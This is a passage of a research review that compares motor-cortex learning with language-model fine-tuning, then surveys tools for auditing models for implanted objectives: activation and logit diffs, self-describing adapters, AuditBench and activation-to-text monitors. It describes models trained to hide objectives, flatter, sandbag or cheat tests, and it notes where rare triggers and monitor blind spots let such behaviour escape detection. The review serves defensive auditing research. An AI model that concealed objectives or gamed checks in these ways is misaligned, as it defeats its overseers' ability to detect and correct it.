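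The result doesn't establish how the brain produced the patterns. Synapses between neurons in the motor cortex may have changed, or other regions may have learned to send it a new combination of inputs. A new pattern across neurons also doesn't have to carry new information. In the three-neuron example, the monkey succeeds with the outside mapping once the first and third neurons can change separately. Those two neurons might now represent "left" and "right", which the brain already represented elsewhere.

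How long an animal spends learning seems to matter more than any fixed limit on its neural activity. Gurnani and Cayco-Gajic (2023) note in a review that the structure of activity behind a stable behaviour can last for years, but they expect it to be more flexible when an animal learns a new skill over a long period. Similarly, the evidence for new computation in language models is stronger after long or broad training than after a few hundred updates.

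### Why new patterns are hard to learn

Researchers can see every connection in an artificial network, so they have used simulations to look for the cause of the difficulty. One natural explanation is that new patterns require larger changes to the synapses. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, tested it in networks of 1,000 simulated neurons whose activity followed two shared patterns. The connections that maintained the patterns had the form

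*W* = *k*₁*φ*₁ + *k*₂*φ*₂

Each *φ* reads the strength of one pattern from the network's activity, and each *k* feeds that strength back to the neurons. Swapping the two patterns turns the sum into *k*₂*φ*₂ + *k*₁*φ*₁, which is the same matrix. The network can therefore exchange the roles of its patterns without changing these connections. Rotating the two patterns within their plane has no effect either. If *K* contains the *k*s as columns, Φ contains the *φ*s as rows and *Q* is a rotation, the new matrix is

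(*KQ*)(*Q*ᵀΦ) = *K*Φ = *W*

Moving the patterns out of the plane, by contrast, makes the *k*s and *φ*s point to different combinations of neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar did this by swapping the first 500 neurons in the patterns with the last 500. After retraining, the new connections were almost uncorrelated with the old ones, whereas they were highly correlated after a swap inside the plane. This result held for three ways of building the network.

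The simulation makes the explanation plausible but partly assumes it. The algebra guarantees that a swap leaves the connections unchanged, but it doesn't explain how the monkey learns to use the swapped patterns. Some other part of the brain would have to do that learning. The outside change was also drastic, since it replaced the whole plane. Wärnberg and Kumar assume, but did not test, that larger changes in the synapses take longer to learn.

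Feulner and Clopath got a different result with recurrent neural networks, in which neurons feed back into one another. They trained the networks to move a cursor, changed the mapping as Sadtler and colleagues had done, and retrained them. During training, each neuron received a correct signal telling it how to change its activity to reduce the error. With this ideal signal, 20 networks learned outside mappings as well as inside ones, about as quickly and with about the same amount of weight change. The weight changes for outside mappings spread over only slightly more dimensions.

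The two simulations don't directly contradict each other, because networks in the second could perform well even when their activity only partly overlapped with the patterns that an outside mapping called for. But the second simulation shows that new patterns don't necessarily require larger weight changes. As in language models, then, the size of the weight changes is a poor guide to whether the patterns are new.

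The networks learned inside mappings better than outside ones once Feulner and Clopath made the training signal less perfect, whether by adding noise to it, sending it to only some of the neurons or allowing only some of the connections to change. A real brain would also have to work out how each neuron affects the cursor. Feulner and Clopath let their network estimate this by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movements. For inside mappings, the estimate was almost as good after six trials as after 50, but for outside mappings the method failed.

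The three-neuron example suggests why. With the inside mapping, the cursor moves whenever *q* changes, so the network can easily learn the connection. Normal activity doesn't move the cursor under the outside mapping, so the cursor's movement gives no information about what to change. The networks learned outside mappings from their own estimates only when Feulner and Clopath introduced the mappings in small steps. Each step presumably left enough of the old activity useful for the network to learn the next one. The monkeys also needed progressive training, though they may have struggled for a different reason.

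A newer model suggests that learning also requires an up-to-date estimate of the manifold. In simulations for *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, the network estimates its own manifold and updates that estimate as it learns. When the researchers froze the estimate, the network performed worse after an outside change, even though the mapping from activity to output could still adapt. The paper predicts that monkeys should recover more slowly if the interface keeps using an outdated manifold, but this has not yet been tested.

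### Studies in humans

Most of this evidence comes from a few monkeys and from one part of the brain. *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (University of Pittsburgh, September 2026) described a test in people by researchers at Yale and the Université de Montréal. Volunteers in an MRI scanner steered an avatar through a virtual world with their brain activity. They adapted quickly when a new mapping stayed inside the manifold but made little progress when it didn't.

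*Accelerated learning of a noninvasive human brain-computer interface via manifold geometry* describes how researchers extract the natural structure of a person's brain activity and use it to build the interface, hoping that people will learn to control it sooner. Aaron Batista, who helped lead the monkey experiments, told the University of Pittsburgh that "breaking those ensembles and building new ones is a slow, gradual process". Batista has a stake in the theory, but the human experiment came from another group and used a different recording method, so it is useful support. An MRI scanner measures blood flow in small volumes of brain tissue, each containing a very large number of neurons, so the human manifold is a much coarser description than the one from electrodes.

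Using scalp electrodes, Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) found in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* that brain activity changed more readily. They had 21 adults practise for less than two hours, in 16 blocks of 20 trials. Each person used one of three interfaces. The first responded to activity over the area that controls the right hand, and people imagined opening that hand. With the second, people tried to move a virtual tail, but imagining foot movements or turning their attention inward would push the control signal the wrong way. The third used activity from across the whole head, and the researchers recalibrated it after every block to fit the person's current activity.

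With the hand interface, practice stretched the manifold along the activity related to movement, which made rest and imagined movement easier to tell apart. With the tail interface, practice deformed the manifold to fit the interface's boundary between the two states. The recalibrated interface produced no such change. This makes sense because an interface that keeps adjusting to its user leaves the user with less to correct.

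Iwama and colleagues define the manifold differently from the monkey studies, so their results don't necessarily show that people formed new patterns within two hours, which would conflict with the results from monkeys. They took the strength of brain waves in five frequency bands at each electrode, 645 numbers in all, and used a method called t-SNE to draw a map in which similar states lie close together. The method preserves small distances well but can distort large distances and angles, so stretching and turning on the map may not correspond to the same changes in the original data. The map also preserved only 20% of the variation in the signals that controlled the interfaces.

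Users of the tail interface could try any mental strategy, so some may have found an old thought or feeling that happened to produce the right signal. That would be reassociation on the scale of the whole brain. The study was also small, with an average of seven people per interface. It shows that practice with a fixed interface can reorganise large-scale brain activity within hours, but not whether individual groups of neurons produced patterns that were new to them.

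### How far the comparison with fine-tuning goes

Two parallels with fine-tuning hold up fairly well. Monkeys and language models both tend to reuse existing activity patterns when learning is quick, and both can develop new ones with longer training. In both, learning can also change internal activity on familiar tasks without changing behaviour. Beyond these parallels the comparison is weaker, because researchers measure different things in brains and models, and the tendency to reuse patterns probably has different causes in each.

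| | Brain-computer interface experiments | Fine-tuning studies |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers record | about 90 units, or signals that pool many neurons | any activation in the model |
| Connections | usually unknown | all weights, before and after |
| Does success require new patterns? | the researchers decide | usually unknown |
| Effect of activity on output | exactly known for the cursor | requires patching or steering |
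| Training signal | rewards and visible errors | gradients for every trainable weight |

Studies of models have the advantage in the first two rows. When researchers record only 90 units, a pattern that looks new may already exist among the millions of neurons around them, and neurons that nobody recorded may change a lot even if the recorded pattern stays the same. Without measuring the synapses, researchers can't easily tell whether the motor cortex itself has changed or only its input.

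The brain experiments have the advantage in the next two rows. Someone who trains a model on risky financial advice doesn't know beforehand whether the data require anything the model lacks. If the model then reuses old features, the reason may have more to do with the task than with how models learn. Sadtler and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the two kinds of mapping for difficulty and changing only whether success required patterns outside the manifold. One of the closest equivalents in the fine-tuning literature is the letter-counting experiment by Jain and colleagues, which varied how much practice each model had in pretraining.

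The finding that new patterns are hard to learn may not apply to language models, mainly because their training signal is different. If Feulner and Clopath are right, monkeys struggle because they can't work out how their neurons affect the cursor. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error. In the three-neuron example, it would push the first neuron up and the third down from the first trial, although the two had never differed before. A language model might therefore leave its usual patterns much sooner than a monkey. Reinforcement learning gives a noisier signal, so it may be somewhat closer to the monkeys' situation.

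Fine-tuning favours reuse because strong existing pathways receive larger gradients. Feulner and Clopath propose a different mechanism, so the similar results don't confirm each other as strongly as they seem to. We also can't convert trials into updates. A session of 600 trials has about as many steps as a short fine-tune, but we can't infer what a model can learn in 600 updates from a monkey's failure to learn in 600 trials.

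The intrinsic manifold also differs from a model's set of features. It consists of the few patterns that explain most of the shared activity, while a model may have millions of features, many of which are active on only a tiny share of text. A feature for one small town, for example, would explain almost none of the variation in a model's activations, so it could lie well outside the main patterns even if it had existed since pretraining. Finding that fine-tuning moved activations outside these patterns would therefore be poor evidence of a new feature.

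Researchers could adapt the monkeys' task to language models by shuffling the activations between two layers. They would record a middle layer on varied text and find the directions in which its activations vary most. In one copy of the model, they would shuffle the activation strengths along those directions before passing them to the next layer. In another, they would shuffle the individual coordinates, so that the later layers would need activations outside the usual range. They would match the two shuffles for initial damage to the model's predictions, then freeze the later layers, train the earlier ones to restore those predictions, and compare how many updates each copy needed.

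The earlier layers could in principle learn to undo either shuffle, so the experiment would measure how strongly training favours existing patterns, not whether new ones are possible. Running it with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would also test whether a noisier training signal makes a model rely more on its existing patterns, as it did in the simulated networks.

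## What this means for detecting implanted objectives

An auditor checking a model for an implanted objective may want to know whether the model has one, what it concerns and which inputs trigger it. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model may have no harmful goal even if an auditor discovers that someone fine-tuned it on medical text. An auditor who sees a model write insecure code may not know what made it do so.

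Auditors face a different difficulty depending on whether fine-tuning reweights existing features or creates new ones. Suppose someone has trained a model to recommend reckless investments, and the auditor has a dictionary of the starting model's features. If training only reweighted those features, the dictionary probably includes one for recklessness, and the auditor can check whether that feature has become stronger on ordinary text. But harmless training can also strengthen it. Fine-tuning on crime novels, for example, might cause the same change.

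If training rewired the model, the recklessness feature may look normal until the trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has only a 1% chance of including it, and even if it did, averaging over the prompts would shrink the trigger's effect by a factor of 10,000. The auditor's best hope is that the model also reacts a little to other inputs. This is realistic because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the behavior.

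If training created a new feature, the starting model's dictionary has no entry for it, and an auditor who sees a higher reconstruction error can conclude only that something changed. Delta-Crosscoder avoids this problem but requires training a new dictionary for every pair of models.

Simpler comparisons of the two models don't need a dictionary. They test for any consistent difference, so they can work whether fine-tuning created new machinery or reweighted existing features. For the same reason, their success doesn't show which of the two happened.

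### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced one such method, the Activation Difference Lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in October 2025. The experiment that turned a joke about a barista into investment advice was part of it. They run the starting and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position *j*, they compute the average difference:

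δⱼ = average over all texts of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(starting)]

Averaging a shift over many texts preserves the part that is the same on every text and mostly cancels the part that varies. For example, suppose the constant part has a length of 1 and the varying part has a typical length of 10. If the varying parts are independent across texts, averaging over 10,000 texts reduces them to about 10/√10,000, or 0.1. The constant part, which was too small to notice on any single text, is then about ten times as large as what remains of the varying part.

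The researchers next turn the vector into words using Patchscope, which inserts a multiple of the vector into a prompt made of words repeated on either side of an arrow. The model continues the pattern by naming something related to the vector. The model with the implanted preference for cats produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers also use the vector to steer the fine-tuned model on 20 ordinary requests, choosing the largest multiple that leaves the answers coherent.

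They then give these words and answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which can send a few prompts to both models before it describes what the fine-tuned model learned. Another language model, given the correct answer, grades the description from 1 to 5. The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 20 had learned false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six gave hints about a secret word and one was the model that preferred cats.

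| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or higher (% of organisms) | Grade of 4 or higher (% of organisms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the chat-only agent also received normal answers to the same 20 requests. But a grade of 2 requires only the broad objective. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify baking as the subject, while higher grades required specific claims such as the oven temperature. For a misaligned model, it had to identify either the subject of the training data or that the advice was bad. The 91% therefore mainly measures how often the agent found the subject, and the 30% is a better guide to how often it found out what the training had taught.

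An auditor may not have the exact starting model. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat-trained starting model with the raw pretrained one for five sets of false facts in two models. The difference then also included all the effects of the chat training, but the agent did about as well. The narrow training had left a stronger constant trace than the much broader chat training before it.

### Why the traces are so readable

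Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by always shifting its activations towards baking. The data contains no other subjects, so training never penalises the shift on text about something else.

To test this, they removed the shift while the fine-tuned model ran. If *P* projects an activation onto the direction of δ, the operation replaces the fine-tuned activation with

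*Ph*(starting) + (*h*(fine-tuned) − *Ph*(fine-tuned))

This restores the starting model's value along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. It made all three fine-tuned models tested worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions also made it worse, so its result is hard to interpret.

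The constant shift fits the finding by Wang, Engels and colleagues that a rank-64 adapter added almost the same direction to every text. But the test measured how well the models predict documents, not whether they still treat the false facts as true. The shift could be a by-product that makes baking words more likely, while other changes store the false claims. A readable trace is useful to an auditor either way, but it may not be the mechanism that produces the objective.

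The traces faded when the researchers mixed unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data. A constant shift towards baking then raises the loss on the unrelated examples, so training favours confining the shift to text about baking. With enough web text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models still learned the false facts, though less well in some cases, most clearly in a small Llama model.

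Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Training on a broad field, such as medicine, fell between chat training and narrow fine-tuning. The 91% success rate therefore applies to unusually uniform training data. Minder and colleagues draw the same conclusion and warn that narrow model organisms may be poor substitutes for models that acquire a behaviour during broader training.

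### Comparing output scores

In August 2026, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, described a method that works better on mixed data and doesn't need activations. It uses only the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. For a token *v* after text *x*, the method computes

Δ(*v*, *x*) = logit of *v* in the fine-tuned model − logit of *v* in the starting model

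One method lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position in a set of ordinary texts, then shows the auditor the tokens that appear on the most lists. Reasonable settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions in each and 100 tokens per list. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the average token would appear on about 23 of the 30,000 lists, so one that appears on thousands is easy to spot.

Comparing logits before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that chatting with the model would miss. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after a sentence about football from one in a billion to one in a million. The model will still almost never write "cake" there, but its logit has risen by about 6.9 relative to tokens whose probabilities didn't change. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens this way than with the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of narrow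 and unrelated data they tried, and an agent that received the tokens also scored better.

When a model has learned about several subjects, the tokens can be hard to sort, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the synthetic training documents. An auditor could easily mistake these traces of formatting for part of an objective.

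They also tested the method on a copy of a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues taught their model 52 false claims about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it makes no sense in the dish. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to conceal this objective.

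Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements. Many of the top tokens were forms of "AI", which relates to the claims' shared subject. Tokens for some claims appeared only when the text was relevant to the claim. For instance, words for colours appeared with Spanish text, and one of the claims was that reward models favour Spanish answers that mention a colour.

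The one-third match is less impressive than it sounds, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of claims. The list covers so many subjects that common tokens such as "math" and "JavaScript" could match an entry by luck. Running the same comparison on a harmless fine-tune would show how many matches to expect by chance. An auditor who saw "chocolate" without having the list would still have to work out its connection to reward models. The tokens are still good leads, and Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as an early step in an audit.

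The method was developed on the assumption that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing behaviour, but it doesn't depend on that assumption, because a new feature that affected the output on ordinary text would also change the logits. A behaviour that stays completely inactive without its trigger would not change the logits on ordinary text, whether fine-tuning created new features or reweighted existing ones.

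### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to report what fine-tuning had changed. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They began by making thousands of fine-tuned versions of one starting model, each with a known label *y*. Then they trained a single LoRA adapter *A* that works with all of them, by minimising the average of

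−log P(*y*ᵢ | question, model *M*ᵢ with *A* added)

If the adapter learns a general way to read weight changes, adding it to an unfamiliar fine-tune should make that model describe itself correctly.

In their main test, each fine-tune made the model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a trigger containing a three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on another 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" without the trigger. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, the fine-tuned models' answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses based on their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. With the adapter, an auditor could learn about as much as from 20 questions that included the trigger.

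The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on, and on weight differences of higher rank than those in its training data. It worked well on fully fine-tuned Gemma models and less well on Qwen ones. But it had learned to report only one kind of change. On models trained on news stories, it scored 1.25, while an adapter trained on such models scored 4.22. This is a serious limitation because an auditor usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect.

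Finding the trigger was much harder. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, but the adapters recovered none of the 100 codes in any of the five models tested. This is no better than random guessing, which would be right once in 1,000 attempts.

One suggested reason is that the adapter only has to activate some version of the hidden behaviour to name the topic, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from the part of the network that detects the code. A detector can be easy to run but hard to reverse. Similarly, if a computer program checks a password against a scrambled copy, anyone who reads the program can see what it does after a correct password without learning the password.

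This is roughly what one would expect if a new detector activates an existing response. The topic has many connections to the rest of the model and can show up in several ways, but the code may affect only the detector. The result doesn't prove this, since the adapters might have needed more or better training. But it suggests that an auditor can know exactly what a model has learned to do without knowing when it will do it.

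### Auditing without the starting model

All of these methods compare two models. An outside auditor may have only the final one, and the human teams in the Anthropic auditing game had no access to the starting model either. Three of the four teams still found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*), but Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. A game with one model and four teams also gives only a rough idea of how well any one tool works, and people can't play it again once they know the answer.

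Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that automated auditors can attempt as often as necessary. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. For each behaviour, they trained one version on conversations that demonstrate it and another on documents that describe it. They then trained separate copies of each version not to admit to the behaviour, using two methods, one of which worked better than the other. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

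The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows results for some of the tools, averaged over the 56 models with 16 attempts at each.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits (%) |
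|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Another model writes many pieces of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0 |
| Another model sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2 |
| Another model writes the first words of many answers for the target to finish | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools use only text. They put the model in situations where its training not to confess has less influence. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote messages as the user, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated this pattern and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a model trained on conversations.

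The second result is more surprising because, when Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour into the model with conversations, they computed the loss only on the assistant's messages. That stage never directly trained the model to write as such a user, but the link between Anthropic researchers and praise apparently affected how it writes users too. The auditor found the condition that triggers the behaviour in this experiment, but not in the one with three-digit codes. A condition that people would naturally mention in conversation is probably much easier to find than an arbitrary string.

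### What activation tools added

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. On models given the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools.

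The documents probably make an audit easier because they describe the behaviour, so the model learns to produce text about it and features related to those words become active. Conversations teach the model the behaviour without describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that all their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed through more varied training.

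One case fits the prediction that auditors can watch known features. A model trained on documents had learned to criticise proposed AI regulation. With chat alone, the auditing agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight when given a sparse autoencoder made for Llama 3.3 70B, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. The autoencoder helped even though it came from a model without the hidden behaviour. But the agent succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and 15 times with each of two of the text-based tools.

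Across all the models, the sparse autoencoder added little. The researchers read its features on 50 general prompts, so they would miss any that activate only under special conditions. Rewiring predicts this difficulty, but poor filtering of the features could produce the same result. The low score doesn't show that the hidden behaviours used new features.

Sometimes the tool found the right feature but the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The dictionary showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A stronger agent might well have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents improve.

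Steering models towards honesty also created false leads. The models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating the confessions. This matters more outside the benchmark, where an auditor can't check a suspicion against the correct answer and the steering itself may have produced the confession.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

Some newer tools turn activations into sentences, which are easier to use than long lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

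|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalising the writer for moving too far from its earlier style. The resulting descriptions are readable but can contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

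The tool helped explain a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a user whose first language was Russian well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original languages. The model could already represent a user's native language, so training had probably connected that representation to weak or irrelevant cues. The fault was accidental, but an auditor would investigate an implanted objective in much the same way.

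Automated agents also used the tool to investigate the Anthropic model with the hidden objective. They were better at finding the cause of its misalignment than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment, which agents in earlier work could not do. This is encouraging for auditors who have only the final model.

The descriptions can still miss a small objective. They leave 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the objective's whole effect could fall within that part, just as a small new feature can fall within a crosscoder's error. The two copies are also trained on text similar to pretraining data, so they get little training in describing an objective that is inactive on such text.

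The tool can also be used as a monitor that reads activations while the model is working for real users. A monitor only has to detect the behaviour once a user supplies the trigger, whereas an auditor has to find the trigger in advance. If fine-tuning reuses old features to produce the response, a monitor that already tracks those features has a good chance of detecting it. Detection isn't guaranteed, since language probes missed the signal from the Latin trigger in Gaperon, and removing a persona direction after training eliminated only part of the misalignment in Nadaf's experiment.

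Monitors of this kind are becoming more important because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards practical safety work, and cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text. Lindsey reports that they can catch problems invisible in a model's outputs, but aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

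### How many alarms would be real

A reliable monitor must not flag harmless models, but most of the tests above can't measure whether it does. All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, and so do the 33 model organisms used to test the Activation Difference Lens. An agent that called every model suspicious would never be wrong about whether a hidden behaviour existed, and would only have to work out what it was.

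Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game that included harmless models. Two of the five models deliberately performed badly on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result shows that it can be hard to tell whether anything is wrong with a model even when an auditor knows what kind of problem to look for.

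False alarms matter most when implanted objectives are rare. Suppose a company hosts 1,000 fine-tuned models and 10 of them have implanted objectives. A tool detects 90% of the objectives and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other models. It finds 9 of the 10, but it also flags 5% of 990 models, or about 50. The probability that an alarm is real is

(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 990) = 9 / 58.5 ≈ 15%

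Only about 9 of the 59 alarms are real, even though both of the tool's error rates seem low. Investigating all 59 may be worthwhile if an implanted objective could do serious harm, since it is far less work than investigating all 1,000 models. But a company that banned every flagged model would mostly ban harmless ones.

Reuse makes the 5% figure hard to achieve, because harmless training can strengthen the same features as an implanted objective. In Nadaf's experiment, for example, a tool that measured only the log-probability of misaligned answers would have flagged both the misaligned model and the one trained on harmless data.

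Suppose, for example, that a tool measures how much a feature for recklessness has strengthened. Among harmless fine-tunes, the change follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The tool flags any model above 1.64, which includes 5% of the harmless ones. If the harmless fine-tunes being tested vary more than those used to choose this threshold, and their standard deviation is 2, the tool flags about 21% of them. Even if it still detects 9 of the 10 implanted objectives, it also flags more than 200 harmless models, so only about 4% of the flagged models have an implanted objective.

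Running a second test on the flagged models helps if the two tests' errors are unrelated. With the original error rates, an equally accurate second test would leave about 8 real alarms and 2 or 3 false ones. But two tests that rely on the same persona feature would tend to flag the same harmless models. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms, about 25 would remain alongside the 8 real ones. It would be better to combine tests that measure different things, for example by using a change in activations to choose models and then checking their conversations for unusual behaviour.

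Better comparisons can also reduce false alarms. An auditor who has found the subject of a fine-tune could train a harmless model on that subject, as Vetter and colleagues did, and check which differences remain. This would be expensive for 1,000 models but practical for 59.

Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would make about 9 of 14 alarms real. Even if the tool raised no false alarms, an auditor would have to test it on about 600 independent harmless fine-tunes to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%, far more than any of these studies used. Those models would also have to resemble the ones the auditor expects to see, because a tool can produce little or no signal on one kind of harmless training and a strong signal on another.
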